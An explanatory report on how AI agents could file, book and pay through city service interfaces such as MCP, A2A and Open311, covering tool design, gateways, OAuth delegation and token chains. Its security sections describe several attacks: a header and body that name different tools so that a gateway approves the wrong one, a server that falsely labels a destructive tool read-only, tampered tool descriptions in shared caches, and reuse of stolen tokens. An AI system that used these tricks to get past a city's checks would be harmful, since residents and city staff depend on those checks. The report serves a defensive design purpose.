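# AI agents acting on city services through standard interfaces: security, permissions and accountability

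## City services, their APIs and the agents that call them

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal someone has given it. Many of those actions are calls to outside services, such as a shop, a calendar or a government office. City governments run many services that people would gladly use through an agent, and since 2025 a few cities and civic groups have set up standard interfaces that let agents reach city data. So far, almost all of these interfaces only let agents read data. Filing a report, booking an appointment or paying a fee through an agent is harder, because the city has to know who is calling, limit what the caller may do, and find out afterwards what happened and who is responsible.

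### Basic terms

An API (application programming interface) is a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. To show the next bus, a phone app sends a request to the transit agency's API and receives a few lines of structured text, not a web page. The documentation lists the requests the API accepts and what each must contain. Until recently, a human programmer read that documentation and wrote code to send the requests.

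A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software that turns some of that text into requests. Developers usually do this with tools. A tool is a named operation with a description and a schema (a formal list of the inputs it takes). The model writes the name of a tool and values for its inputs, then the software makes the call and adds the reply to the model's input.

In New York, 311 is the phone number and website for non-emergency city services. The civic technology group BetaNYC wrote *nyc-311-mcp*, a program that offers four tools to AI assistants. It is an MCP server, meaning that it follows the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which an AI application finds and calls the tools that a server offers. If a driver asks whether she has to move her car tomorrow, the model selects the city calendar tool and fills in the date. The program then queries the city's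 311 API and returns the status of alternate-side parking, rubbish collection and schools, and the model uses the parking status to answer her.

An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The term comes from the law of agency, which has long dealt with people who sign, buy and sell for others. A principal may be a resident, a law firm, a property manager or a city department.

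### Ana's three errands

Ana and her city are fictional. The streetlight outside her building has gone out, her parking permit expires this month, and she needs an appointment at the registry, which issues birth and marriage certificates. She asks her assistant to deal with all three.

Each errand involves the same five parties. Ana is the principal and her assistant is the agent. The developer is the company that makes and runs the assistant, and Ana has an account there. The city runs an MCP server that offers tools to assistants like hers. The server connects to the department's own system, which differs by errand. Public works has a queue of service requests, the transport department has a permit database with a payment processor attached, and the registry has a calendar. These systems may well come from three different vendors and keep separate lists of users.

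They also need different things from Ana. Many cities take a streetlight report from anyone, without asking for a name. For the permit, the city has to check that she lives in the parking zone and owns the car, then charge her. The appointment may be free, but slots are limited, and nobody else can have the one Ana's assistant books.

City services are easier to compare if one sorts them by what a single call can do, whatever department they belong to.

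| What the call does | Example | What a mistaken call costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public data | Tomorrow's parking rules | A wrong answer for Ana |
| Reads personal data | Ana's permit record, with her address and number plate | A stranger learns it, and nobody can take that back |
| Changes a record | The streetlight report | A crew drives out to a working lamp; staff can close the report |
| Spends money or a scarce place | The permit fee, the registry appointment | A refund in the one case; an empty slot in the other |
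| Moves physical equipment | Switching a lamp, lowering a bollard | Possibly an injury, before anyone can reverse it |

Calls that change a record, spend something or move equipment are write actions. One errand often mixes several kinds of call. Renewing the permit, for example, means reading Ana's record, charging her card and writing a new expiry date. The line between public and personal data is also not always clear. BetaNYC's server can look up any 311 request by its number and returns the address as the city's API supplies it. The city treats that as public data, but a noise complaint tied to one address is close to personal data.

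### The interfaces cities had before agents

Cities have let outside programs into their systems for years, and three standards show how differently they can go about it.

Ana's streetlight falls under Open311, whose specification is *GeoReport v2*. It covers non-emergency problems that have a location, such as graffiti and potholes, and is meant to let both governments and third-party developers build apps that send reports to the same official contact centre as the phone line. A program can list the kinds of problem a city accepts, fetch the details that each kind of report requires, look up existing reports singly or in bulk, and submit a report, which is the only method in the specification that writes data. If a city's system cannot issue a report number at once, the program gets a temporary token and later uses a sixth method to exchange it for the number.

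According to the City of Austin's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a program making a submission need only send a service code, the latitude and longitude, any attributes the service requires, and either a photo or a description. Austin blocks identical submissions to reduce spam and makes developers manage their own users, which can include blocking a person at the city's request. Other cities have been more cautious. According to its *CSB API Documentation*, St. Louis adopts the standard except for the submission method, so outside programs can read information but not submit any. Boston's documentation from December 2024 shows that the city limited each user of its Open311 API to 10 requests a minute unless they had applied for a key with a higher limit.

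Open311 was designed for developers whose apps would call it. The standard requires a key when a program creates a report, and the key belongs to the developer. The report can include the resident's name and e-mail address, but these fields are optional and nobody verifies them.

NGSI-LD, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, describes the state of things in a city, whereas Open311 handles complaints about them. It represents each thing as an "entity" with an identifier, a type, properties and relationships to other entities. A streetlight might have a location, a power state and a link to the cabinet that feeds it. Programs can query entities (such as all lamps within 200 metres that are off), subscribe to changes, and create or update entries. Sensors write much of the data, and dashboards read much of it. If the city has connected a lamp's power state to a controller, updating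 that property switches the actual lamp. The standard lets whoever deploys it decide who gets access, which is workable when the callers are mostly the city's own sensors, departments and contractors, but is a weak basis for giving access to callers the city doesn't know.

The Mobility Data Specification has a smaller group of callers. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation started it in 2018 for rental scooters and bicycles, and the Open Mobility Foundation now maintains it. Operators use it to send the city data on vehicles and trips, and the city uses it to publish rules that software can apply, such as a cap on the number of scooters in a district, a lower speed limit in a park, or a parking ban on one street during a festival. The operator's system reads the rule and adjusts the fleet. Of the three standards, this is the closest precedent for a city directing other people's software,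 but it works because the operators are a handful of companies that need the city's permit to do business. The developer of Ana's assistant holds no such permit and may have no relationship with her city.

### What cities offer to agents now

Boston, the best-known case, launched an MCP server over its open data portal in October 2025, according to StateScoop's *Boston's CIO wants the public — and other city governments — to use his...*. The portal's data includes property records, trash schedules, snow emergency routes, building permits and 311 requests. In Data-Smart City Solutions' podcast *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall*, Santiago Garces, the city's chief information officer, explained that an assistant can use the server's tools to search for relevant datasets, fetch an explanation of each dataset's fields, and run queries on the data. One simple benefit is that residents can find data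 without knowing how the city labels it. City staff label datasets by department, and a resident who wants to know about road repairs has no reason to search for "PWD", the Public Works Department.

MCP Market's *Boston Core*, a directory entry from the month of the launch, describes the server as read-only and credits the city's technology department with building it. As of August 2026, the city's page about generative AI, City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, covered staff use and an AI search tool but did not mention the server. The code provides stronger evidence. The city published a template for building such servers, and in *OpenContext* its author, Raman, signs as a member of Boston's Department of Innovation and Technology and includes a ready configuration for Boston's portal. Together with Garces's interviews, this establishes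 that the server exists and that the city built it.

It is less clear whether residents can connect to the server. StateScoop reported that Garces planned to add public access in the coming months. In a later interview for Civic Roundtable's *Spotlight on Service*, around the time of the 2026 World Cup, he spoke of the server as opening the door for both staff and the public, which could mean that public access was already available or still planned. The template has also been adapted for other cities' data. Glama's directory listing *OpenContext* describes a version for San Diego's map data, with some 700 layers, based on an earlier version for Worcester. The listing does not prove that either city runs one.

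In New York, the initiative came from BetaNYC, a group outside government. It announced four servers in 2026 in *New Amsterdam's Open Government History*, and its catalogue, *AI tools*, now lists seven, covering 311, council legislation, procurement, spending, the city's laws, state legislation and the grants that council members hand out. BetaNYC wrote them with AI coding assistants, and its staff reviewed and tested the code. The 311 server is expressly not a city product, and the city has not endorsed it. But it uses the city's official 311 API, which the City of New York's *NYC API Developers Portal* lists among its featured offerings. A New Yorker who uses the server therefore relies on the city for the data and on BetaNYC for everything between the data and her assistant. BetaNYC wants the city to do more of this work. It has called for secure APIs across government and warned that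 newcomers without guidance will build interfaces that overwhelm the existing infrastructure.

Hayal Oezkan, a Zurich city employee, wrote an MCP server as an open-source project, and the web firm Liip hosted it on its own servers so that people could connect without installing anything. It gives access to more than 900 datasets through six APIs, including parliamentary records, geodata and live figures from 36 parking garages. Liip then added tools from ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions using the city's website, which brought the total to 23. All the tools that Liip describes only look up information.

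France has done the same nationally. *Intelligence artificielle*, a guide from the country's open data portal, data.gouv.fr, includes instructions for connecting a chatbot to the portal's own MCP server. Documentation hosted on Mintlify describes the server as open to everyone without a key, on the grounds that read-only tools need no authentication. That reasoning is sound for public data, but it would not hold for a read-only tool that could open someone's permit record.

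### What an MCP server adds to an API

All this data was already public, and much of it already had an API, so it is fair to ask what the extra layer achieves. The most useful measurement comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies other federal agencies with buildings and technology. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues at the GSA tested chatbots on two federal datasets in July and August 2025. CDC PLACES contains health estimates for small areas and has a simple structure. USAspending tracks federal contracts, grants and loans, and its API has over a hundred endpoints (separate addresses for different requests).

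They first tested the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash), asking each chatbot 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending. They asked each question ten times, in a new chat every time. On questions that asked for a specific figure, the chatbots were right 2.1% of the time for PLACES and never for USAspending. On questions about how the data were compiled, they scored between 88% and 100%, so a user who checked only those answers would have been wrongly reassured. The chatbots often made a simple mistake with PLACES, looking for 2022 figures in the 2022 release when they appear in the 2024 release.

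In a second round of tests, Mendoza and colleagues tried to find where GPT-4.1 was failing by giving it six questions per dataset under seven kinds of prompt. Naming the dataset hardly helped. When the model had to write the API request itself, the request was valid 17% of the time. When the researchers pasted the API's reply into the prompt, the model answered correctly almost every time. Its weakness was in fetching the data, which is the step an MCP server takes over.

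In the last round, the team built a server for each dataset and tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without it. Accuracy rose from 18% without the servers to 95% with them. The model then answered every PLACES question correctly and 89.5% of the USAspending questions that the tools covered. One of the USAspending failures happened because a government endpoint was down.

The effect needs some discounting, but it is large enough to remain afterwards. Only the rise from 18% to 95% compares scores from the same model. The near-zero scores come from different models, and for PLACES the questions also differed, because the team wrote ten new ones for the last round, partly to exercise the tools it had just built. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better unaided.

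Three further USAspending questions were beyond what the tools could do, and the results on these matter more for cities than the headline figure. The model had tended to give no answer without the server, but with it, the model sometimes used an unsuitable tool and confidently returned a wrong answer. In a test that only involves reading data, this failure produces a wrong number, but with a write tool it could report Ana's streetlight as a pothole.

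### Whether an outside agent can change anything

As of October 2026, no city appears to run an MCP server that lets residents' own agents file, book or pay. The servers in Boston, Zurich and France read data, as do BetaNYC's.

The city has plans, or at least intentions, to go further. Garces has named permitting and recreation facility reservations as systems that agents could reach through an MCP server. Interviewed for *How one big city is letting AI agents in* (Rodriguez Alvarez, 2026), he gave submitting a service request as an example of what the protocol makes possible, while the article presents open data as the low-risk place to begin. He told Civic Roundtable that people could "one day" pay a parking ticket through ChatGPT, once the city can verify that they authorised the payment. Boston has launched a first version of a reusable digital identity for that purpose, but it serves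 vendors who register with the city and is not yet available to residents like Ana.

Some agents already file reports for residents, but they are provided by the city. CivicPlus, which sells software to local governments, offers cities an assistant that asks a resident about a problem, collects the location, category and pictures, and submits the request to the city's 311 system. CivicPlus notes that the assistant can submit requests only in categories that don't require the user to sign in. Cincinnati added a similar assistant to its 311 website, according to the City of Cincinnati's *ECC Launches First-In-Region Chat Technology for 311 City Services* (2026). In both cases, the city chose the supplier and can switch the assistant off, but it has no such control over an assistant that Ana brings herself.

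The remaining, older route is through 311 APIs such as Austin's Open311, which accepts reports from outside programs. The City of Austin's *Open311 terms of service*, which are still available on what looks like a test copy of the city's website, let approved key holders submit reports on issues that the city selects. New York also has an access tier for creating 311 requests, which requires an administrator's approval. A developer with such a key could connect an AI assistant to the API, and Ana's streetlight report would go through like any other. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. Austin would receive the developer's key, coordinates and a description, with nothing to show whether Ana had typed the report into an app or a language model had composed it. There is no equally open standard for the permit or the appointment.

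## What a standard interface defines and what it leaves to the city

MCP could support all three of Ana's errands because the protocol defines only how a program requests an operation and receives the answer. The city must decide everything else, including which operations to offer (the tools) and who may use them, how often and under what conditions (the policy). Two cities could both comply fully with MCP while one accepts anonymous streetlight reports and the other has no reporting tool.

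The standard addresses policy mostly by requiring a city to have one. *Tools* (2026), a section of the Model Context Protocol specification, requires a server to check its inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up what it returns. The specification doesn't set the rate or define who counts as a resident. In their overview of the standard, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that it "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leave consent and access control to whoever builds the software.

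### One streetlight report, step by step

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Suppose Ana's city runs a server that follows it, and her assistant is trying to report the lamp.

The assistant first needs the server's address. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardizes internet protocols, agents have no standard way to find which web domains run an MCP server. The draft proposes a standard method, but for now Ana or the developer has to supply the address.

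The assistant can then send a discovery request. Every server must reply with the protocol versions and kinds of features it supports, and should include its name. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) makes this request optional, so the assistant may call a tool without it and handle the error if the versions don't match. The protocol doesn't verify the server's name. Anyone can run a server called "City Public Works", so the name is not a reason to trust the server with Ana's address.

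Next, the assistant asks for the list of tools. For the streetlight, the city's entry might read:

- **Name:** `report_streetlight`
- **Description:** Report a streetlight that is out, flickering or damaged. For exposed wires, call the emergency number.
- **Inputs:** `pole_number` (text, required); `problem` (one of "out", "flickering" or "damaged", required); `note` (text, optional)

MCP defines the format of each tool's entry in the list, and the city writes the content. The city may also show different lists to callers with different permissions, so that `renew_permit` appears only after Ana has signed in. A caller can still guess the name of an unlisted tool, so the server has to check permission again when a call arrives.

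The model picks the tool and fills in the inputs, and the assistant's software sends this request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: report_streetlight

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "report_streetlight",
    "arguments": { "pole_number": "E-4417", "problem": "out" },
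    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleAssistant", "version": "3.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are headers, which describe the request, and the text below is the body. The body contains the tool's name, Ana's inputs and some details about the assistant's software. Nothing in the request identifies Ana, so if the city wanted to know who was asking, the assistant would have to add an access token (a time-limited credential) in another header.

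The server checks the inputs, files the report in the public works queue and returns a report number. If no pole has the number given, the server returns an error message that the model can use to correct the number and try again. The server can also request more information, in which case the assistant repeats the original call with the answers attached. A city could use the same mechanism to ask Ana to confirm a payment.

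A dropped connection is harder to handle. If the server files the report but the connection fails before the report number reaches the assistant, the assistant must send the call again as a new request with a new ID, according to the Model Context Protocol list of changes. The city may treat that request as a second report. A duplicate streetlight report does little harm, and Austin already blocks identical submissions. But a repeated booking could take a second registry slot, and a repeated renewal could charge Ana twice. The booking and renewal tools need a way to recognise a repeat, such as a reference number that the assistant sends both times.

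### Why each request now stands alone

Before July 2026, an assistant using a remote server typically began with a handshake, received a session number and attached it to every later request. This tied the assistant to one copy of the server unless all the copies shared a store of sessions, as Model Context Protocol (2026) illustrated when announcing the draft of the new version. The new version drops both the handshake and the session. Each request carries what the server needs to interpret it, so a city could run ten copies of its server during a snowstorm and let any of them handle the next request.

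Some errands still need memory from one call to the next. To book the registry appointment, the assistant might hold a slot in one call and confirm it in another. The server can return a reference for the held slot, which the model passes back in the second call. If callers have to sign in, the server should check each time that the caller is entitled to use the reference. Otherwise, anyone who learned it could take Ana's slot.

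The other major change concerns gateways, which check, limit and record calls before they reach a city's systems. Under the old version, the tool's name appeared only in the request body, so a gateway had to parse the whole body to find it. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026), the proposal behind the change, gives this as its main reason. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, recalls that in most cases he had seen, organisations never wrote rules for individual tools because enforcing them was too expensive and fragile.

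Assistants now have to copy the method and the tool's name into headers, as in Ana's request. A gateway can count `report_streetlight` calls from each caller, or switch off `renew_permit` during an outage, by matching a few short strings. It still has to decrypt the connection, since HTTPS encrypts headers too, but it no longer has to interpret the body. The city can also have assistants copy selected inputs, such as the district, into headers so that the gateway can use them to route calls. Headers shouldn't include names or addresses, because network equipment along the way can read and log them.

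A caller could abuse this shortcut by naming a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body, so that the gateway approved the first while the server ran the second. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose header and body do not match. Older versions of MCP have no such rule, so a gateway that relies on headers should refuse requests that use those versions.

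Refusing older traffic would cut off residents whose assistants still use an older version. Körbächer suggests sending that traffic down a separate path where the gateway does inspect bodies. Cities would probably need that path for a while, since most companies were still running the previous version when the July version came out, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that publishes on agent standards. Boston launched its server nine months before the July revision.

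### One general tool or several narrow ones

A gateway that reads only a tool's name may not be able to tell what a call will do. The specification illustrates the new headers with a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs a command on a database in a chosen region. The headers show the tool and the region, but the command stays in the body. Körbächer gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten such calls a minute. The new headers make that limit easy to enforce, but a single call could still copy an entire table. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, makes the broader point that traditional firewalls cannot inspect the intent behind a message.

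Ana's city could give agents access to its streetlight queue and permit database through one general tool, `run_query`, or through a narrow tool for each operation. The choice matters most when an agent makes a mistake.

| | One `run_query` tool | Several narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes | A database command | A pole number and a problem from a fixed list |
| A mistake when reading | Fetches every permit holder's address | Asks for the wrong permit, which the server can refuse |
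| A mistake when writing | Closes every open report in the city | Files one report about the wrong lamp |
| What the headers show | Someone ran a command | Someone reported a streetlight |
| A request nobody foresaw | The agent can often write a command for it | No tool fits |

The entry about closing every report describes a familiar database accident. If an agent's command to close one report doesn't specify which one, the database closes every report. `report_streetlight` has no input that could cause this. An agent can still repeat a small mistake many times with a narrow tool, so the city needs to limit how often each caller can use it.

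For public data, the general design can be the better choice. Boston's server uses this design, and city staff could hardly write a separate tool for every question a resident might ask. If the server can reach only public data and has no permission to change it, a bad query produces a wrong answer or slows the database.

Narrow tools limit the damage from mistakes more reliably than they prevent them. When no tool fits, an agent may use an unsuitable one, as the model in the GSA's tests sometimes did. If a city offers tools for streetlights and potholes but none for traffic signals, some reports of broken signals will probably end up in the streetlight queue. The city could add a tool that passes any other request to 311 staff as plain text. Writing, testing and maintaining each tool is a burden for a small city, but the extra work seems worth it for personal data and write actions.

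### What a "read-only" label is worth

MCP lets a server attach four labels to a tool, indicating whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes could destroy something, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside parties. Ana's assistant can use these labels to decide when to stop and ask her. Accurate labels for `report_streetlight` would say that it can write but is not destructive, since it only adds a record. Repeating the call is safe only if the city filters out duplicates.

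These labels are the server's own claims. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives the example of a server that labels a tool read-only and then deletes the user's files. During the design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an assistant could use a label it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the protocol treats every label as a hint and requires assistants to distrust hints from servers they have no other reason to trust. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. Many servers omit the labels, and assistants vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

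Even accurate labels protect Ana more than they protect the city, because a badly built assistant can ignore them. If public works wants a tool that cannot change records, it should give the server a database account without write permission. A command to delete records then fails regardless of the tool's label or the model's goal. An accurate read-only label also does not protect Ana's privacy if the tool can open her permit record.

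### When a city would also need A2A

With MCP, the city offers a set of operations, and the only agent involved may be Ana's. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for cases where the other side is also an agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines its basic document, the Agent Card, as a file in which an agent's operator describes the agent's identity, skills, address and how to sign in. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the card has a fixed location on the operator's web domain, so an assistant needs only the city's domain to look for the card. The format documented by Google Cloud includes a field for digital signatures, which can help show who issued the card but not whether the agent does what the card describes.

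The unit of work in A2A is the task. Suppose Ana has moved within her parking zone, and the address on her car registration no longer matches her lease. Her assistant explains this in a message to the city's permit agent, which opens a task with its own ID. The task moves from "submitted" to "working", and then to "input required" when the permit agent asks for a utility bill. *A2A Protocol*, a developer's notes on the standard, lists these states. Once Ana supplies the bill, the permit agent can finish the task and return the renewed permit.

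Throughout, Ana's assistant sees the card, the task and its state. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, A2A assumes that each agent's tools, memory and plan are hidden from the other. The city can therefore rebuild its permit agent without breaking anyone's assistant. But her assistant cannot tell how the permit agent reached its answer, and the city has added a second language model to the process, one that acts with the city's authority.

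Slow work alone doesn't justify A2A, because MCP has an optional extension for long jobs, in which the server returns a reference and the assistant checks back later. A city needs A2A when its side has to handle questions that nobody could put into a schema beforehand, such as those raised by Ana's mismatched documents. The streetlight and appointment cases don't raise such questions. For the permit, the city would probably use both standards, with A2A between the two agents and MCP between the permit agent and the permit database.

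### What the protocols lack for governance

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined how well MCP, A2A and three other protocols support groups of agents that must make decisions under rules. They checked the specifications, as they stood in June 2026, for six requirements: membership (how an agent joins or leaves a group), deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit record that lets others reconstruct a decision. They drew these requirements from political theory, parliamentary procedure, research on multi-agent systems and standards for companies. Each protocol earned two points for a requirement it fully met and one for a requirement it partly met, for a maximum of 12.

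| Protocol | Purpose | Partly met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools and data | Audit | 1 of 12 |
| A2A | Handing tasks to other agents | Membership | 1 of 12 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Structured messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation | 2 of 12 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 of 12 |
| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation records on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 of 12 |

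No protocol fully met any requirement, and none offered anything for voting, dissent or escalation to a human. These gaps matter less for a city than they appear to. Kang and Diponegoro chose the requirements themselves, and had in mind agents that make decisions together, such as five company agents judging whether a design meets compliance rules. Ana's assistant doesn't need a voting system to report a streetlight. They also counted only what each specification contains, and acknowledge that people can build working governance on top.

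The scoring is debatable in places. MCP earned its one point because its sessions keep track of a connection and its tools return structured replies. A2A earned nothing for audit, even though one of its extensions attaches identifiers that link related calls, which seems at least as useful. Kang and Diponegoro examined the November 2025 version of MCP. The July revision removed the sessions they cited but documented standard names for the identifiers that let staff trace one call through several systems, so it's unclear what MCP would score now.

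Two of the findings do matter to a city. None of the five protocols sets out when a decision must go to a human with authority over it, and neither MCP nor A2A produces a log that would reveal tampering. Kang and Diponegoro gave MCP no credit for letting a server ask the user for input during a call. That is right for a city, because asking Ana to confirm her renewal is different from sending her disputed case to a permit officer. A city that wants such a log, or a way to send cases to an officer, has to build it.

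### One standard for many cities

If every city adopts the same protocol, people can find a weakness once and fix it for everyone. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, worked with MCP's creator, Anthropic, and the protocol's maintainers on guidance for securing it. A town with two IT staff could not produce similar guidance for its own interface. Shared rules also make gateways cheaper, since ordinary web equipment can now filter MCP calls.

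The objection is that a shared flaw reaches every city at once, and the July revision gives evidence for both sides. The announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a gap in the sign-in process that could make an assistant mistake one sign-in service for another. The new version closes the gap by requiring assistants to check which service sent a reply. One change to the standard addressed the problem for everyone, but until then an assistant could follow the rules correctly and still have the gap. Ana's city can't install the fix itself, because the check runs in her assistant and the assistant's developer has to add it.

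Shared code can also spread mistakes. A bug in Boston's template could have been copied into the versions adapted for other cities' data. Körbächer describes a faster way for errors to spread, which arises when a server lets shared caches store its list of tools. If someone tampers with a stored description, every assistant that uses the cache receives the altered version until it expires. This would affect the users of one server, so it shows how quickly a bad description could spread but isn't evidence of a failure across cities. Most city servers also offer only public data so far, which limits the damage a shared flaw could do.

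On balance, the case for a common standard looks stronger, because separate interfaces would also have flaws and far fewer people would be looking for them. This judgement rests more on general reasoning than on any record of attacks on cities, and it would weaken if a city relied on MCP for all its protection. A database account without permission to delete records still prevents deletions through that account when the protocol fails, and a phone line can still take streetlight reports while the MCP server is switched off.

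## Who is calling: identity and delegation

When Ana's assistant reported a broken streetlight, the request contained the name of the assistant's software and nothing about Ana. A city can accept that for a streetlight report, but it needs to know more about the caller before it renews a parking permit. It might ask four separate questions.

| Question | What could answer it for Ana's permit | What the answer leaves open |
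|---|---|---|
| Which software sent the call? | An ID that the assistant's developer controls | Which of its thousands of users the call is for |
| Which running agent sent it? | An ID for one session of the assistant | Whose errand the session was carrying out |
| For which person? | Ana's sign-in with the city | Whether Ana or a program made the call |
| Did that person agree? | A record of what Ana approved and when | Whether she wants this particular renewal |

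Suppose Ana has two conversations open with her assistant. She asked on her phone when her permit expires, and on her laptop she asked for a renewal quote but told the assistant not to buy anything yet. The city then receives a call to `renew_permit`. Even if the city is certain that the software is genuine and that Ana signed in, it can't tell from this which conversation the call came from or whether she agreed to pay. A record of consent isn't enough by itself either, because the city still has to know that it was Ana who ticked "I agree".

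*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, separates authenticating the agent's software from authenticating its user. Authenticating the user includes recording what they have delegated. The paper also points out that people give agents much looser instructions than they give a web form. Pressing a "Renew" button is a clear request, but if Ana tells her agent to "sort out my parking", she could mean renewing the permit or only checking for fines, and no sign-in system can determine which.

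### Acting for Ana or acting as Ana

The simplest way for Ana to give her assistant access is to hand over her city password. Parecki's *Evolution not Revolution*, a talk on MCP and sign-in standards, lists the problems with this. Ana has no obvious way to withdraw one program's access, and she has to trust the program not to store the password, look at other records, or delete her account. The city also can't distinguish the assistant from Ana.

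OAuth is a family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. One of them, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), defines two ways of acting for someone else. In impersonation, the agent has some or all of Ana's rights, and the system receiving the call can't distinguish it from Ana. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the system can identify it as acting for her.

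Impersonation can still have tight limits. For example, a token that identifies only Ana might allow a single renewal within the next ten minutes. But the city can't tell from that token that an assistant is acting for her, which matters most after a fault. Suppose a bug makes the assistant order duplicate permits for hundreds of residents. If they all shared their passwords, the city's records show only hundreds of residents ordering duplicates, and staff can stop it only by locking people out of their own accounts. If each token identifies both the resident and the assistant, staff can find every affected account and block the assistant while residents continue to use the website.

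### How Ana's assistant gets a token

MCP makes sign-in optional, so a city can leave its public-data tools open. For servers that do require it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a sequence based on OAuth. Besides the assistant and the city's MCP server, it involves an authorization server, which checks who Ana is and issues access tokens. The city may run this sign-in service itself or use someone else's. For the permit, the sequence goes as follows:

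1. The assistant calls `renew_permit` without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of a document that explains where to get one.
2. The assistant reads the document, which lists the sign-in service the server trusts, and fetches that service's technical details.
3. The assistant generates a random secret and opens the city's sign-in page in Ana's browser. The request contains the assistant's ID, the permissions it wants, the address of the permit server, and a hash of the secret (a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original).
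4. Ana signs in on the city's page, so the assistant never receives her password. The page shows which program is asking for access, and she approves.
5. The sign-in service sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
6. The assistant sends the code and the original secret to the sign-in service, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token.
7. The assistant repeats its call with the token in a header. The server checks the token and renews the permit.

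Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 can't exchange it for a token, because only the assistant has the secret. The token can contain Ana's identifier and the ID of the assistant's software, which is enough to distinguish the assistant from Ana. The token's permissions, covered in the next section, determine what it lets the assistant do.

The assistant includes the permit server's address so that the token will be valid only there. A city might use one sign-in service for permits, the registry and the library, each with its own MCP server. If an attacker took over the library's server, they would receive a token whenever a resident's assistant renewed a book. If those tokens worked everywhere, the attacker could use Ana's to order a copy of her birth certificate from the registry. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires every server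 to reject tokens that weren't issued for it. This protection works only if the sign-in service writes the intended server into the token. Not every service supports this, so a city should check before buying one.

A stolen token still works at the server it was issued for, where the thief's requests look legitimate. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. South also describes FAPI, a stricter set of OAuth rules for high-risk services such as bank transfers, which ties each token to a cryptographic key so that a thief needs the key as well. FAPI is probably stricter than necessary for library loans, but it could be worth using for payments.

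The sequence only partly answers the question about consent. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that OAuth captures consent once, and an agent may then make hundreds of calls that the person never pictured. A valid token shows that Ana gave the assistant access to her permit, but not that she wants to renew it today.

### When one system calls another

The permit server now has to call the permit database. It can't forward Ana's token, because MCP forbids that. If servers forwarded tokens, each system along the way would hold a credential it could reuse elsewhere. The server needs a new token for the database, and token exchange is a standard way to get one.

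The server sends the sign-in service Ana's token and a token that proves its own identity. If the sign-in service approves the request, it issues a new token for the database that names Ana as the subject and the server as the actor, the party acting for her. If the server sends only Ana's token, this is impersonation, and the request to the database appears to come from Ana alone. MCP doesn't prescribe either method. South found in 2025 that servers often relied on custom arrangements for this step.

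Token exchange can also record a chain of agents. In the case of Ana's mismatched documents, her assistant hands the matter to the city's permit agent, which then calls the database. The main contents of the last token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://signin.city.example",
  "aud": "https://permit-database.city.example",
  "sub": "ana-7f3",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://permit-agent.city.example",
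    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.example/client.json"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the sign-in service that issued the token (`iss`) and the only system that should accept it (`aud`). The subject (`sub`) is Ana. The outer `act` field identifies the permit agent as the current actor, and the inner one identifies Ana's assistant, which acted earlier.

Under the standard, the database may base its decision on Ana and the permit agent but not on the assistant, because earlier actors are listed for information only. To block a faulty assistant, the city has to act earlier, at the sign-in service or the permit agent. The chain may also be incomplete because, according to an IETF draft on actor chains, token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path across successive exchanges.

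A chain also makes it harder to withdraw access. Exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Ana cuts off her assistant, the database token may keep working until it expires. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts 60 seconds, which would keep that gap short. South considers withdrawal across long chains largely unsolved, particularly where agents can create more restricted copies of a token without contacting the sign-in service.

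### What the July 2026 revision changed

The July revision of MCP made six changes to tighten sign-in. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that none introduces a new concept and that they mostly clarify how established OAuth practice applies to agents. Two of the six affect whom the city trusts, as does a separate decision in the revision to phase out the usual way of registering assistants.

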